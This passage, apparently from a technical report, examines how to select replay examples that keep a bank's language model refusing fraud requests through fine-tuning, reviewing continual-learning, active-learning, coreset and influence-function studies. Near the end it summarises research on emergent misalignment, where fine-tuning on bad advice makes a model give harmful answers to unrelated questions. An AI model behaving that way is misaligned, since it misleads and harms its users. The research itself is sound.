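Adding and subtracting the true labels yᵢ splits this into the gradient of the original training objective at w and the same gradient at w*, which is zero because w* minimized that objective. In logistic regression, training with soft targets on all the old inputs is therefore equivalent to training again on all the old labels.

A small set of anchors leaves an error equal to the sum of φᵢ[h(sᵢ(w)) − h(sᵢ(w*))] over the omitted inputs. The ideal anchors would be the inputs whose predictions will change most, but w isn't known in advance. For small changes, the error is approximately G(w − w*), where G is the sum of φᵢ h′(sᵢ) φᵢᵀ over the omitted inputs and h′ is the curvature p(1 − p). Khan and Swaroop suggest keeping the inputs that account for the largest eigenvalues of the full matrix, summed over all inputs. These eigenvalues correspond to the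 directions of greatest total curvature. In their experiments, they instead kept the inputs with the highest h′, which takes less computation.

The simpler rule omits φ, which mattered in two ways in the worked examples. Without φ, the rule can choose many near-identical borderline requests from one topic because it doesn't favor variety. It also undervalues anchors far from the boundary that keep the steepness from changing, whose large x more than makes up for their low curvature. The curvature argument is therefore less favorable to borderline anchors in its full form than in the version Khan and Swaroop tested.

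Both versions depend on the change being small. For a fall of 1, multiplying the original curvature by the drift predicts pulls of 0.010 for the clear-cut anchor and 0.248 for the borderline one, reasonably close to the true 0.017 and 0.240. For a fall of 6, it predicts 0.06 and 1.49, but the true pulls are 0.79 and 0.55. Khan and Swaroop criticize quadratic penalties on the weights for relying on "stale" curvature from the old model. Their own penalty recomputes the predictions as the weights change, but they still use the old curvature to select the inputs, so an input that looked unimportant beforehand stays excluded however far the model drifts.

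Their experiments cover fairly small changes and small models. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones without any 9s, then added the 9s. With soft targets on about 2–5% of the old data, the model nearly matched full retraining. Replaying the same images with their true labels did much worse when the memory was small, as the pull of 0.45 from a hard-labeled borderline anchor would suggest. They report that randomly chosen memories were often much worse too, but give no figures. On CIFAR-10, a gap to full retraining remained even with half the old data in memory, though adjusting the temperature of the soft targets reduced it.

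Anchors can be artificial inputs instead of real examples. Khan and Swaroop proved that a set of artificial inputs can reproduce the full gradient for logistic regression, and that the size of the set depends on the number of independent directions in the features, not the number of examples. Calculating the right weight for each input requires all the old data, so the result is hard to use directly. In *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an approximation instead. After each task, they fit a small set of artificial feature vectors and weights whose total curvature matches that of the new data and the previous memory combined.

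They tested this on ImageNet, divided into ten tasks of 100 classes, with features from a large pretrained network that they left unchanged. With a memory equal to 0.3% of the data, accuracy was 60%, compared with 30% for replaying random images. With 2%, accuracy reached 74%, close to the 77.6% from training on all the data at once. The method also beat replaying random images with soft targets, so soft targets alone don't explain the gain.

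On a two-dimensional toy problem, the training points that most resembled the learned vectors lay close to the decision boundary, although the procedure didn't require this. The match is again exact only near the current weights, so it favors inputs that resist small changes. A bank also couldn't use these vectors as ordinary training examples, because they are lists of features that don't correspond to any request. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (2025) generalizes the theory in another way, by storing a richer statistical summary of the old model, which leaves the anchors less to correct.

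Function-space regularization doesn't require borderline anchors. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) describes such a penalty that takes its anchors from the "consolidated interior" of what the network has learned, well inside the boundary.

Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, question whether selection matters. They prove an upper limit on the error after replay that depends on how many examples a learner stores but not on which ones. The proof assumes that the stored examples are independent random draws from the old task, which isn't true when someone picks them by curvature. The limit is also useful only when the examples far outnumber the weights, so with 100 anchors and billions of weights it can't rule out a benefit from choosing well. Peng and colleagues expect selection to help when the old data include unusual cases.

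### When the features move

All these derivations treat φ(x) as fixed. That is accurate when developers freeze a network and train only its last layer, as Jung, Lee and colleagues did. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the earlier layers too, which changes the features.

Khan and Swaroop's exact result then fails because the network's sensitivity to its weights is no longer the same at w as at w*. The part of the gradient that used to be zero is now nonzero, and it pushes the new model away from the labels of examples that the old model fitted badly. Khan and Swaroop point out that the same term appears in knowledge distillation (training one network on another's predictions), where it may be useful. Pan and colleagues likewise assume that these sensitivities change little during training.

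For small changes, *InstructReplay* derives a version of the linear picture for language models. At each position in an anchor's text, let q₀ be the original model's probabilities for the next token and q the current ones. The gradient is q − q₀, and the original curvature is diag(q₀) − q₀q₀ᵀ, the many-token equivalent of p(1 − p). Some changes to the weights may have no curvature, so the anchors don't initially resist them even though they alter behavior elsewhere.

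The token-level formula also weakens the link between curvature and refusal. Suppose the bank's model always refuses a phishing request but opens with "I can't" half the time and "Sorry" the other half. Whether the model refuses is as clear-cut as possible, but the curvature at the opening token is high. As an anchor, this request would resist small changes in how the model words its refusals and perhaps, because the weights are shared, some changes in whether it refuses. Selecting anchors by token-level curvature could therefore pick requests whose refusals vary in wording instead of requests near the boundary between refusing and answering.

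Larger changes are harder to predict. With fixed features, keeping an anchor's logit in place requires restricting the weights, which also protects other inputs with similar features. A deep network could instead change its features for the anchors alone, keeping their outputs correct while the behavior around them changes. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens with realistic anchor sets. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* describes its theory as exact for a linear last layer on a frozen network and as a local approximation for full fine-tuning, and leaves the case of changing features as an open problem.

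## How the budget decides which examples are worth selecting

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, high-curvature examples had their largest advantage over random ones when the memory was smallest. Research on active learning and coreset selection has mostly found the opposite pattern, in which typical or easy examples work best with a small budget and harder ones become useful only as the budget grows. The bank has room for only 100 anchors, so the choice of anchors depends on whether this latter pattern also holds for preserving behavior.

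### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning reduces the number of examples people need to label. An algorithm trains a model on the few examples labeled so far, picks more from a large unlabeled pool for people to label, and repeats until the budget runs out. Under uncertainty sampling, a traditional rule, it picks the examples on which the current model is least certain, such as those with the smallest margin.

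A simple threshold problem shows how choosing which requests to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose every request has a known harmfulness score, the right policy is to refuse everything above some unknown threshold, and we want to misjudge at most a fraction ε of requests. If we label requests at random, we learn only that the threshold lies between the highest-scoring request labeled "answer" and the lowest-scoring one labeled "refuse". With m labels, that gap contains roughly 1/m of all requests, so we need about 1/ε labels. Alternatively, we can collect 1/ε unlabeled requests, sort them by score and ask for the label of the middle one. If the label is "refuse", the threshold must be lower, and the upper half needs no labels. Repeating this on the remaining requests takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. Each step picks the request that most evenly splits the remaining possible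 thresholds, so this binary search is a form of uncertainty sampling. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta describes a problem that takes a million random labels but only about 20 chosen ones.

The saving can disappear when the learner has to find more than a single number. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* considers points on a circle that a straight line divides into two classes. If one class is a small slice containing a fraction ε of the points, every algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε labels, because it has to find the slice before it can search for the ends. If the slice contains one in every thousand points, finding it takes hundreds of labels, and locating both ends then takes about 20 more.

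Uncertainty sampling can also overlook a region permanently. Dasgupta describes data in four groups along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the examples. A small random sample will probably come only from the two large groups, so the first threshold falls between them, in the third group. From then on the algorithm requests labels only for examples near that threshold and never for the second group, which the model labels confidently and wrongly. However many labels it gets, its error settles at 5%, although another threshold has an error of 2.5%. More careful algorithms avoid this by tracking every threshold that fits the labels so far and requesting a label for any example that two of them classify differently.

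Noise limits the gain further. If the best available classifier has an error rate of ν, then in the worst case any active learner needs a number of labels proportional to ν²/ε², compared with ν/ε² for random sampling. When ν is 5% and ε is small, active learning can therefore reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about 20.

### Typical examples first, uncertain ones later

These results describe how the number of labels grows as the target error shrinks, so we can infer little from them about the first few labels. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argued that the best strategy at that stage is the reverse of uncertainty sampling.

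They divide the data into two regions and assume a separate learner for each. Region 1 contains a fraction p of the data and takes fewer examples to learn. Its error after m₁ examples is E(m₁), where E is a decreasing function. In region 2, the error after m₂ examples is E(αm₂), so if α = 0.1, it takes ten examples there to get the effect of one in region 1. The total error is

p·E(m₁) + (1 − p)·E(αm₂).

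Adding one example from region 1 reduces the total by about p·|E′(m₁)|, and adding one from region 2 reduces it by about α(1 − p)·|E′(αm₂)|, where E′ is the slope of E. In Hacohen and colleagues' example, E(m) = e^(−m), p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. After a random sample of size 1 (the units are arbitrary), these reductions are 0.36 for region 1 and 0.02 for region 2. After a sample of size 10, they are 0.0003 and 0.016. They are equal at a size of about 4.7. Below that size, the easy region (region 1) should get more of the budget than random sampling would give it, and above it the hard region (region 2) should.

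Hacohen and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the preference switches from the easy region to the hard one if the error falls faster than any power of m. Errors in practice often fall like a power of m, but a switch can still occur. For example, E(m) = 1/(1 + m) produces one at about 7.9. The regions differ only in how many examples it takes to learn them, and the model doesn't involve a decision boundary. For a simple nearest-neighbor classifier, the densest part of the data can serve as region 1, which is the reason for choosing typical examples.

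Their algorithm, TypiClust, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the unlabeled images alone, to get features that reflect their content.
2. Sort the images into as many clusters as there will be labeled examples at the end of the round.
3. From the largest clusters that have no labeled example yet, take the most typical image in each, meaning the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbors.

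When each round added one to ten labels per class, TypiClust clearly beat random selection, while the other active-learning methods did no better than random or did worse. In one test by Hacohen and colleagues, a method that also learns from unlabeled images reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten labels chosen by TypiClust, 39.4 points more than with ten chosen at random. Typicality and variety both contributed. Accuracy fell when the team selected the most typical images without clustering, because these closely resembled one another, and also when the team selected a random image from each cluster.

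Hacohen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty sampling fails at low budgets because a network trained on ten images can't identify which others are borderline. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose images for a second network, ten at a time. These truly borderline images gave even worse results than the ones selected using barely trained networks, which were probably close to a random selection. The bank's finished model can also measure accurately how borderline each request is, but this experiment shows that accuracy alone doesn't make borderline examples useful to a model trained on only a few examples.

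Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) add a middle phase in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*. They start from a known upper limit on a classifier's true error, which is the sum of four terms: its error on the labeled examples, the mismatch between those examples and the full data, the complexity of the functions the classifier could fit, and a statistical term that shrinks like 1/√m. They prove that for some sequences of labels, the largest term changes as labels are added. They found the order of the changes by experiment. Mismatch dominates first, and typical examples work best. Coverage of the feature space matters most in the middle phase, and methods that spread out their choices do well. Uncertainty sampling works best only in the last phase, when the remaining errors matter most.

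| Data and features | First switch (labels) | Second switch (labels) | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 5,000 | 8,300 | 500 and 830 |
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 6,700 | 37,900 | 67 and 379 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained features | 700 | 11,000 | 7 and 110 |

Without pretrained features, uncertainty sampling became effective on CIFAR-100 only after three quarters of the 50,000 training images had labels. The switching points are approximate, because Machnio and colleagues found them by fitting straight-line segments to noisy curves. Their statistical criterion kept improving up to five segments, the most they tried, but they chose three as the simplest adequate description. Changing strategy at these points worked better than using a single strategy throughout, but they located the points using completed runs, which nobody has when deciding whether to switch.

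Typicality also depends heavily on the features used to measure it. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, TypiClust passed 50% accuracy with features from one pretrained network, but with features from another it barely beat random selection at the same budget. A bank that chose typical fraud requests by embedding distance would also risk doing little better than random selection.

### Choosing a training subset from labeled data

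Coreset selection looks for a small subset of already labeled data on which a new model can train almost as well as on the full dataset. This is closer to the bank's problem in one respect, because no further labeling is needed.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analyzed a perceptron, a classifier with a straight boundary, in N dimensions, with P training examples labeled by a second "teacher" perceptron. They trained a new perceptron on only the examples with the smallest margins. When P/N is large, these hard examples beat a random subset of the same size because they locate the teacher's boundary precisely. When P/N is small, they do worse than a random subset, and the examples with the largest margins do better, since these easy examples are enough to establish roughly where the boundary runs. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same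 switch when trained on parts of CIFAR-10.

Even with plenty of data, keeping only hard examples requires accurate scores. If the scoring network's boundary is at an angle to the true one, examples near its boundary may be far from the true one. In the perceptron theory, when the angle is 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. This is another reason to measure the bank's refusal rates on the model to be preserved instead of a substitute.

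Later theory supports the switch. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that keeping hard examples (with a slight modification) is optimal when examples are plentiful relative to the number of dimensions, and that keeping easy ones is optimal when examples are few. In the simulations of *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), a small set of hard examples is best only if the data are abundant and come from an accurate source. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues more broadly against ranking examples by any score when keeping 30% of the data or less.

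Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, measured how poorly a model can perform when trained on hard examples. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by number of forgetting events and trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of them. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Images kept | 70% of data kept | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
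| Random | 94.3 | 93.4 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Hardest | 95.4 | 95.3 | 90.6 | 62.7 | 34.0 |
| Easiest | 91.5 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 81.0 | 80.6 |
| Equal numbers from each band of difficulty | 95.2 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 81.8 | 59.4 |
| The same bands, after removing the very hardest | 95.4 | 95.0 | 93.0 | 90.9 | 85.7 |

Zheng and colleagues blame a loss of coverage. Easy images tend to lie where the data are dense, so a small set of only hard images leaves the most common kinds of image without a close match. They measure coverage by the average distance, in feature space, from a test image to the nearest selected one. With 10% of the data kept, this distance is 0.589 for randomly selected images and 0.631 for the hardest ones. With 70% kept, the two distances are almost the same.

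Their own figures show that coverage in this sense is only part of the explanation. Training on the hardest 20% of images gives 62.7% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for a random 10%, even though the hard set is twice as large and has slightly better coverage (0.580 compared with 0.589, where lower is better). Which images the hard set contains must matter too. Restoring coverage by sampling every band of difficulty raised accuracy at the smallest budget from 34.0% to 59.4%. Also discarding the hardest 30% of the dataset before sampling raised it to 85.7%. Presumably some of the discarded images had wrong labels, and others were too unusual to teach the network much about other images.

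### Where easy examples stop being the better choice

The budget at which easy examples lose their advantage could depend on the data or on the model trained on them. In an experiment to separate these possibilities, Liu and colleagues selected two sets of images for each budget. The easy set contained the images that a short training run learns first. The coverage set came from herding, which selects images to match the class average. The crossover is the number of images per class at which the coverage set begins to give higher accuracy than the easy set.

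They made both selections once, using a ResNet-18, and then trained other networks on exactly the same images, so any change in the crossover had to come from the network. On small images from ImageNet-100, the crossover was 57 images per class for ResNet-18 and 85 for a version with twice as many channels in every layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Selection | 40 per class | 55 | 65 | 80 | 100 | 130 |
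|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Easy | 27.1 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 36.1 | 37.6 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Coverage | 23.3 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Random | 19.2 | 25.1 | 30.4 | 33.9 | 38.3 | 43.7 |
| Double width | Easy | 26.0 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 34.5 | 37.2 | 41.5 |
| Double width | Coverage | 19.9 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 33.9 | 39.3 | 43.6 |
| Double width | Random | 16.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 29.7 | 34.6 | 38.7 |

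At 65 images per class, the coverage set is better for ResNet-18, but the easy set is better for the wider network. Using the coverage set on the wider network because it did better on ResNet-18 would lose about 3 points of accuracy. The budget at which the better set changes depends on the network because accuracy with the coverage set is 3.4 to 7.3 points lower on the wider network than on ResNet-18, while accuracy with the easy set is at most 2.5 points lower. On ResNet-18, easy images are no better than random ones at 100 or more per class.

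This comparison is between easy images and a varied set, and neither set consists only of borderline images. Herding can pick both clear-cut and borderline images, as long as their average is close to the category's. The crossover at 57 images per category therefore means that at some point a varied set becomes more useful than a set of easy cases, many of which may resemble one another. It doesn't mean that the bank should switch to borderline anchors at that size.

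Network width is only one influence on the crossover, and often a weak one. Enlarging the images from 32 to 64 pixels across, without adding detail, moved the crossover from 85 to 57, or to 67 with the lists frozen. Liu and colleagues got a similar shift, to 63 or 64, by keeping the images the same and changing how coarsely a single layer samples its input. On images with real detail at 64 pixels, networks of half, normal and double width all had crossovers between 53 and 59. On the full ImageNet, the same range of widths moved the crossover by less than 2 images per class with one score for easiness and by about 7 with the other. Liu and colleagues had noticed that the crossover in Sorscher and colleagues' plots seemed to occur at a fixed number of examples per parameter. These results rule that out as a general rule, since the number of parameters varied 15-fold on ImageNet.

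The result was different on a small Vision Transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The coverage set performed best at every budget tested, starting from 25 images per class. It was 1 to 3 points better than random images, while the easy images that had worked well for ResNet-18 were at most 0.9 points better. The transformer learned poorly, reaching about 30% test accuracy at 250 images per class and only 49% on the full data. The result is a reason not to assume that selection rules carry over from one architecture to another. It is weaker evidence about transformers in general, and easy images could still be the best choice below 25 images per class.

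### The gain over random selection

Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 selection methods, including random selection with and without equal numbers per class, on four image datasets. They also estimated the computing time of most of the methods on all four. On three of the datasets, they made 54 comparisons between a more elaborate method and random selection at the same subset size. The more elaborate method scored lower in 34 of these and beat random selection by more than one point in only nine.

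The largest gain came from herding on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. At 10% of the data, herding was 3.91 points more accurate than random selection, but choosing and training took 2.65 times as long. Random selection would have reached the same accuracy with about 14% of the data. When Liu and Han gave every method the same total time, the best method at each of the 16 time limits was a simple one: balanced random selection, a new random subset in each epoch, or fewer epochs on all the data.

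Part of the disagreement about herding in the literature may come from a programming error. A widely used code library had a wrong sign, so its version of herding picked the image that moved the average furthest from its target. Correcting the sign raised accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% when herding selected 10% of CIFAR-10.

Keeping the images with the highest EL2N scores failed as badly as in the earlier work. With 5% of CIFAR-10, it gave 15.0% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5%. Liu and Han had computed those scores after a single epoch, but even with scores from epoch 20, the method was at least 26 points behind random selection. Spreading the images as far apart as possible, another approach to coverage, also did poorly, apparently because it favors unusual images. But another measure of difficulty, the number of forgetting events, worked well on Tiny ImageNet. At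 10% to 50% of the data, keeping the images with the most forgetting events ranked second on average with a ResNet-18 and first with a small Vision Transformer. So whether hard examples fail depends on the score and the dataset as well as the budget.

### What carries over to a model that already has the behavior

Nearly all of these networks started without the behavior they were meant to learn, but the bank's model already refuses fraud. Several of the findings depend on that difference.

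The bank gains nothing from active learning's saving in labels, but it can still use binary search to find borderline requests. The engineers could reword a harmless request in small steps until it is clearly harmful, then sample the model's responses at the middle step, then at the middle of whichever half contains the change from answering to refusing, and so on. Two requests on either side of a threshold are then enough to specify it, which supports using borderline anchors, but only where a single threshold describes the behavior. A small region of refusals elsewhere, like the slice of the circle, needs its own anchors.

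The advantage of easy examples at small budgets is also doubtful for preservation. Easy examples help a beginner by teaching the basics, which the bank's model already knows. Hacohen and colleagues' two-region model can represent this existing knowledge as a large number of examples already learned. The 100 anchors are then added far above the switching point, where an example from the hard region is worth much more than one from the easy region (about 60 times as much at a sample size of 10, for instance). But if fine-tuning wiped out most of what the model knew, the effective number of learned examples would fall back toward zero, and easy examples would again be worth more.

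On this view, the right choice of anchors depends more on how much of the behavior would survive without them than on how many there are. The worked example with logistic regression is consistent with this, since clear-cut anchors had a stronger effect than borderline ones only after the behavior had collapsed. None of the studies of active learning or coresets tested this, so it remains a hypothesis.

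Experiments with pretrained networks offer partial support. Pretrained features lowered Machnio and colleagues' first switching point on CIFAR-100 from 67 labels per class to 7. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a Vision Transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection, and found that 10% of CIFAR-10 was enough to match the performance from the full dataset. Prior knowledge therefore reduces the need for easy examples and for data in general. But those networks had only general knowledge of images and still had to learn the classes. Even with good features, typical examples were the better choice at the smallest budgets. If the comparison holds at all, the bank's four or five anchors for each side of a category would fall below the switching point of 7.

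The drop to 34% accuracy is a poor guide to how borderline anchors would perform. Zheng and colleagues trained their network from scratch on only 5,000 hard images. A fine-tuned model keeps any earlier learning that the new data don't disturb, so a topic with no anchors may be unharmed. Soft targets would also remove the wrong labels that probably caused some of the drop.

The argument for variety applies better to anchors, because it doesn't depend on starting from scratch. Two near-identical anchors restrict a model in nearly the same way, whether they are clear-cut or borderline. Coreset methods try to represent all the data, usually in proportion to how common each kind is, but the bank should use more of its anchors for the kinds of request that mortgage training puts at risk, even if customers rarely send them.

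The best choice of anchors depends on the learner in the bank's case too, so the bank can't reuse any of the switching points. They come from image classifiers, vary with details as small as the sampling in one layer, and mostly lie well above the bank's budget. The engineers have to test which anchors suit their own model, and Liu and Han's results suggest two baselines. A clever selection should beat a random one of the same size with the same balance between topics. If 100 isn't a strict limit, it should also beat a somewhat larger random one.

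Selecting examples by score tends to unbalance the classes, so balance needs separate attention. Sorscher and colleagues found that every score they tried on ImageNet made the classes more unequal, and that accuracy suffered until they enforced partial balance. Selecting refusals by how borderline they are could have the same effect on a language model. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B was unstable on copyright but never on self-harm, so a rule that took only the most unstable requests would have filled the buffer with copyright requests and left out self-harm. Each topic therefore needs a quota before any ranking.

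## What influence functions reveal about individual examples

Within each topic's quota, the bank's engineers could rank old requests by how much each one affects the model's behavior instead of by how borderline it is. Influence functions estimate that effect without retraining the model. The method comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017 (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, *Under the Influence*, 2026).

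### The influence formula

Suppose we remove one training example z, retrain the model and compare its loss on a test input before and after. Doing this for every example would take one retraining each. Influence functions instead approximate the result by giving z a tiny extra weight ε, so that the model's weights θ minimize

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ; θ) + ε L(z; θ),

where L is the loss and n the number of training examples. At the minimum, the gradient of this sum is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so the weights move by −H⁻¹∇L(z) per unit of ε. Multiplying by the gradient of the test loss gives the influence of z on the test input:

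I(z, test) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The factor ∇L(z) is the pull of the example on the weights. H is the second derivative of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the training set as a whole resists a move in each direction. Its inverse converts the pull into a movement, which is large in directions where few other examples resist. Finally, ∇L(test) measures how much the test loss responds to that movement. A negative score means that more weight on z would lower the test loss, so z is helpful. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n and changes the test loss by about −I/n. (Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign, so helpful examples have positive scores in their work.)

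The derivation assumes that the weights are at a true minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction there. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions, and the standard corrections change what the score measures. The Hessian H also has a row and a column for every weight, so researchers have to approximate it for language models.

### Why clear-cut examples score near zero

In the earlier logistic regression example, a clear-cut request stored with a refusal had a pull of 0.01, and a borderline one had a pull of 0.45. If someone mislabeled the clear-cut request as "answer", its pull would be 0.99. For inputs with similar features, the borderline request therefore has about 45 times the influence of the correctly labeled clear-cut one, and the mislabeled request has about 100 times the influence, in the harmful direction.

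The model may still depend on clear-cut examples that have low influence scores. Suppose 100 identical, clear-cut refusals are the only training examples about identity theft, and the topic has its own feature with weight w. A mild penalty, (δ/2)w² with δ = 0.216, pulls w toward zero. With all 100 examples, their upward pull on w balances the penalty at w = 4.6. Retraining with fewer examples gives the following results.

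| Examples left | Logit | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.60 | 99.0% |
| 50 | 4.03 | 98.3% |
| 10 | 2.76 | 94.0% |
| 1 | 1.13 | 75.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% |

The influence formula estimates that removing one of the 100 examples lowers the logit by 0.008 and the refusal probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Adding up 100 such estimates predicts that the model would still refuse 98% of the time with no examples, but the true figure is 50%. The prediction is wrong because each estimate is calculated as if the other 99 examples were still present, with their resistance included in H.

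Rare examples score high for the same reason. If the topic has only one example, the formula predicts that removing it lowers the logit by 0.61, over 70 times as much as removing one of the 100. The request is the same, but it has no near-duplicates to take its place.

If mortgage training pulled toward zero in a similar way, the table would also apply to anchors with hard labels. The first clear-cut anchor in a topic would contribute about 26 percentage points, the next nine about 18 together, and the other 90 only 5. That favors using a few clear-cut anchors in every topic over many in one, and suggests that four or five anchors could provide considerable protection.

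### Using influence to fill replay buffers

In *Exploring Example Influence in Continual Learning*, Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2022) use influence to decide which old images to keep. To avoid computing H⁻¹, they make a trial update in which every example in the batch has an adjustable weight, then measure how those weights affect the loss on two small validation sets. One set comes from the replay buffer and represents the old tasks, and the other comes from the new task. This gives each example two scores, which they combine as γI_old + (1 − γ)I_new, choosing γ so that following the combined score harms neither the old tasks nor the new one. To fill the buffer, they group a task's images into one cluster per available place and keep the most helpful image from each.

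In their tests, most old images helped the old tasks and hurt the new one, while most new images did the opposite, but there were exceptions in both groups. On Split CIFAR-10, where a network learns ten classes two at a time, ordinary replay with a buffer of 300 images reached a final accuracy of 34.2%. Accuracy rose to 42.4% when they used the scores to reweight the training loss, and to 43.8% when they also used them to choose the buffer. Averaged over all their experiments, choosing the buffer added only 0.77 points. Sun and colleagues report that the method does poorly when the buffer is extremely small, because the validation set for the old tasks comes from the buffer. They sample 10% of the buffer at each step, which for the bank would mean ten requests to represent 11 categories of harm.

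*Regularizing Second-Order Influences for Continual Learning* (Sun, Mu and Hua, 2023) analyzes a further problem, which arises when selection is repeated. The examples already in the buffer are part of the test set for the next round of scoring, so giving more weight to a stored example z changes the score of a later candidate z′ by −∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z′). This is the influence formula with z in place of the test input. (There is an additional term if z stays in the buffer and also changes H.) A candidate gets a better score if it would change the model in a similar way to an earlier choice. As a result, similar examples accumulate, and an accidental bias in the first selection grows with each round.

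To counteract this, they added a penalty that, in its simplest form, keeps the buffer's total gradient close to that of all the available examples. With 300 images on Split CIFAR-10, accuracy with the penalty was 48.6%, compared with 41.8% for plain influence and 43.8% for the 2022 method. With 500 images, the penalty raised accuracy from 47.1% to 53.1%. A simpler rule that only encouraged variety, without the second-order theory, achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 50.6%.

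Both studies trained small image networks from scratch and are now mainly of historical interest. Later work moved to language models. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) credits LESS (2024) as the first method to use influence to select data for training large language models after pretraining. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) describes scoring each training example separately on the mathematics problems that the model began to solve after fine-tuning and on those it stopped solving, which resembles the earlier split between new and old tasks. *Replay on Demand* (2026) does not fix the share of replay. It selects old and new examples for each batch according to their "reducible loss", roughly the part of the loss that further training could still remove, so the selection changes as the model does.

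### Whether influential examples are relevant

A high influence score is useful only if the example is related to the behavior in question. To test for such a relationship, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence containing a particular grammatical construction from a training corpus. They trained one GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on what was left. One of the constructions was the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". With the largest corpus, 5.6 billion tokens, the model trained on everything could tell correct uses from incorrect ones with 86% accuracy, compared with 54% for the model trained without these sentences. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four constructions.

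Sindlinger and colleagues took the test sentences that only the full model got right and checked whether the ten most influential training sentences contained the removed construction. With the best approximation of H in each case, the share was 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about half for the negation words and for one type of question, 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and at most 35% for facts about the world. Many of the other top sentences were indirectly relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But a plain keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time, so influence functions aren't always the better tool. The models were also small, and the researchers trained each one only once.

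They scored each training sentence by its influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. For reflexive pronouns and negation words, influence on the correct sentence alone wasn't enough. The bank could do the same subtraction with its boundary pairs. An old request might strongly influence the refusal to write a fake invoice merely because it mentions invoices, in which case it would probably also influence the answer about spotting fake invoices. Subtracting one score from the other would reduce this shared influence.

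We can't tell from the experiment whether borderline examples matter more than clear-cut ones. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length so that a few very large ones wouldn't dominate. In logistic regression, this removes the size of p − y, so a clear-cut and a borderline request with the same features and label would get identical scores. Scaling also favored very short sentences, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

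### Whether influence predicts behavior after retraining

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores by removing examples and retraining. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They scored each example by its influence on the misaligned answers, removed a fifth of the data and trained 12 models for each condition.

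| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | almost unchanged |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The scores also predicted misalignment across the whole range. When Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the data, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential produced one about 20 points lower. But training on low-influence examples alone still produced a misaligned model. As with the 100 identical refusals, a low score poorly predicts what an example does without the others.

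The researchers couldn't find a simple description of the influential examples. These tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence. The ranking also depended on the model. Between different models, the rank correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and education advice, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 between training runs of the same model. Filtering OLMo's data worked better with OLMo's own scores than with scores from other models. If anchors behave similarly, reading them or scoring them on a substitute model can't identify the influential ones for the bank.

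Those experiments concern new examples that create a behavior, whereas Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied refusals directly in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They simulated one training step of Llama 3.2 3B on each of 100 refusals and 100 ordinary answers, and measured the effect on a simplified model of refusal built from 75 of Llama's internal features. Single examples often affected unrelated topics. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for ethnic and religious generalizations, and shifted a feature for copyright requests toward answering. An anchor for one topic may therefore have side effects in another, although the simplified model predicts refusals with only 64–70% accuracy, and some of the measured effects may be wrong.

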